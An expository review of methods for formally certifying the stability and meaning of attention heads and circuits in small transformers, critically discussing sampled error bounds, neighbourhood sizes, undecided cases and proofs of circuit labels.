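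Stable attention is not a sign that a head matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1,218 parameters and two heads to find a marked token. In the network they examined most closely, one head's attention was much more stable than the other's because it did not follow the marked token. They then trained 20 such networks and removed one head from each. Accuracy under attack averaged 84.5 per cent when they kept the head with the less stable attention, against 78.5 per cent when they kept the head with the larger gradients. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that a head can be certified as stable and still contribute little to the task.

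### Where the proof relies on sampling

For layers beyond the first, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a straight-line approximation at the original input, as gradient maps do, and add a margin for its error. The error depends on how much the slopes change within the neighbourhood, so bounding it requires something like a smooth gradient. No tight formula for that change is available for a transformer, so they measure the slopes at 30 sampled points, take the largest change and multiply the resulting estimate by a safety factor.

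The largest of 30 samples can be smaller than the true maximum, so the result is not a proof. With a safety factor of 1.5, attacks disproved two certificates for GPT-2's next word by changing the prediction. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius disproved none of the output certificates. The two earlier failures helped guide this choice, so the test is not fully independent. Raising the factor also lowered the certified share at the largest radius from 54 to 40 per cent.

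A bound based on Lipschitz constants can be fully proved, but it is much looser. In a small four-layer transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 per cent of the proved bound. An estimate that far below a proved upper bound may still be smaller than the true error, although the paper treats the gap as evidence that the estimate is conservative. Checking whether the estimate is large enough would require comparing it with the true error.

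Some first-layer results don't use the sampled estimate but have a different problem. At a radius of 0.005, Zhang and colleagues certified the second claim, about a group's share of the attention, in 85.4 per cent of 480 GPT-2 cases, but the claim survived their attacks in only 44.8 per cent. A valid certificate rules out a successful attack, so if both figures cover the same cases and test the same claim, at least 195 certificates are false. The paper lists the higher figure as an advantage, so either the certificates or the comparison must contain an error. The same experiment shows no such conflict for the first claim, about the top token, which makes the results for individual heads more credible.

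### Which inputs the neighbourhood contains

Zhang and colleagues compared their radii with the distances between token vectors in BERT-tiny, a small language model. Among its 30,522 tokens, the closest two have vectors whose largest difference in any one coordinate is 0.030. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are therefore 3 to 7 per cent of the smallest distance between any two tokens, and 1 to 2 per cent of the distance from a typical token to its nearest neighbour.

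The neighbourhood of a sentence in BERT-tiny thus contains no other sentence. A certificate covers attacks that alter the vectors directly, but not synonym swaps, typos or the one-token edits that disrupted SAE explanations. The paper gives no such measurement for GPT-2, so the percentages may not apply to the heads in the table.

To include real text, Zhang and colleagues also built neighbourhoods from five paraphrases of equal length. Each neighbourhood contains the five sentences and all mixtures of their vectors, and extends up to 3,500 times as far as the usual one. In BERT-tiny, one first-layer head kept its top token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases across three sets of paraphrases, and the other in 0 to 57 per cent. The two heads had been indistinguishable with the ordinary neighbourhood. This test is more meaningful, but a researcher could check the five sentences by running the model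 on them. The certificate adds only the mixtures, most of which correspond to no text, and a sixth paraphrase may lie outside the neighbourhood.

Images don't have this problem, because every small change to the pixels gives another image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Hadad and colleagues' radius for CIFAR-10 allows each value to change by almost 4 grey levels out of 255. That range includes many adversarial examples, but it excludes slightly rotated or shifted copies of a photograph, because rotating or shifting can change many pixels by much more.

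### When a verifier cannot prove the claim

A claim can be true even when an attempt to certify it fails. For example, the two-neuron network's output always exceeds 0.7, but interval bounds cannot prove it. Researchers can distinguish loose bounds from real instability by attacking the same cases to find a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues did this for the top token of each attention head.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Survived attacks |
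|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium, second layer | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

The cases between the two columns are undecided, because a stronger attack might break them or a tighter bound might certify them. About 70 per cent of cases in GPT-2 Medium are undecided, so the low certified share reflects the method's limits more than the model's behaviour. The narrow gap in GPT-2 Small's first layer suggests that the low share for head 0.1 mostly reflects real instability, although the paper doesn't report attacks on that head separately.

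*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports that a verifier returned "unknown" for a small transformer on two tasks, even at a tenth of the intended radius, because half the inputs lay close to a kink in the network's normalization step. Crossing such a kink does not necessarily change the network's answer, and Somani found no wrong answers. After Somani retrained the network without normalization, the verifier proved the claim at every radius tested.

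Undecided cases can also leave unnecessary components in a proved circuit. The greedy search keeps a component whenever the verifier fails to prove the claim without it, including when a query exceeds its 45-second time limit.

### Proving what a circuit means

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the network, but the proof does not show what the circuit detects. For a photograph of a bird, the proved circuit contained a first-layer filter that the sampled one lacked. On an altered copy of the photograph, this filter responded strongly below the bird, where most of the alteration was. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the filter helps to stabilize the signal there. Their explanation may be right, but it is based on one picture, and the proof would still be valid if the explanation were wrong.

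To prove a label, researchers have to turn it into a rule that a verifier can check. Somani does this for a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The label becomes a short program that picks the mark matching the opening one, and the verifier confirms that the circuit and the program make the same choice on all 1,280 prompts. Running the prompts would also establish this, apart from rounding errors, but the verifier also proves that the choice stays the same throughout a continuous region, in which every number in the final residual stream can change by up to 0.01.

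However, the proof covers a rebuilt model. Somani started from a variant of GPT-2 with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalization layers, replaced selected attention heads with programs that can be checked by hand, and retrained only the parts that read those programs' outputs. The final circuit has three connections. In a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit Somani could extract without such replacements kept all 144 attention heads. Somani also notes that a circuit chosen to match a program need not be the mechanism the original model uses. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so Somani separately compared exact and rounded results.

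Another approach is to use the explanation as part of the proof. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes how Gross and colleagues used an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy. An explanation that misdescribes the model cannot support a valid proof of this kind, so the proof tests the explanation as well as the behaviour. So far, this method too works only on small models.
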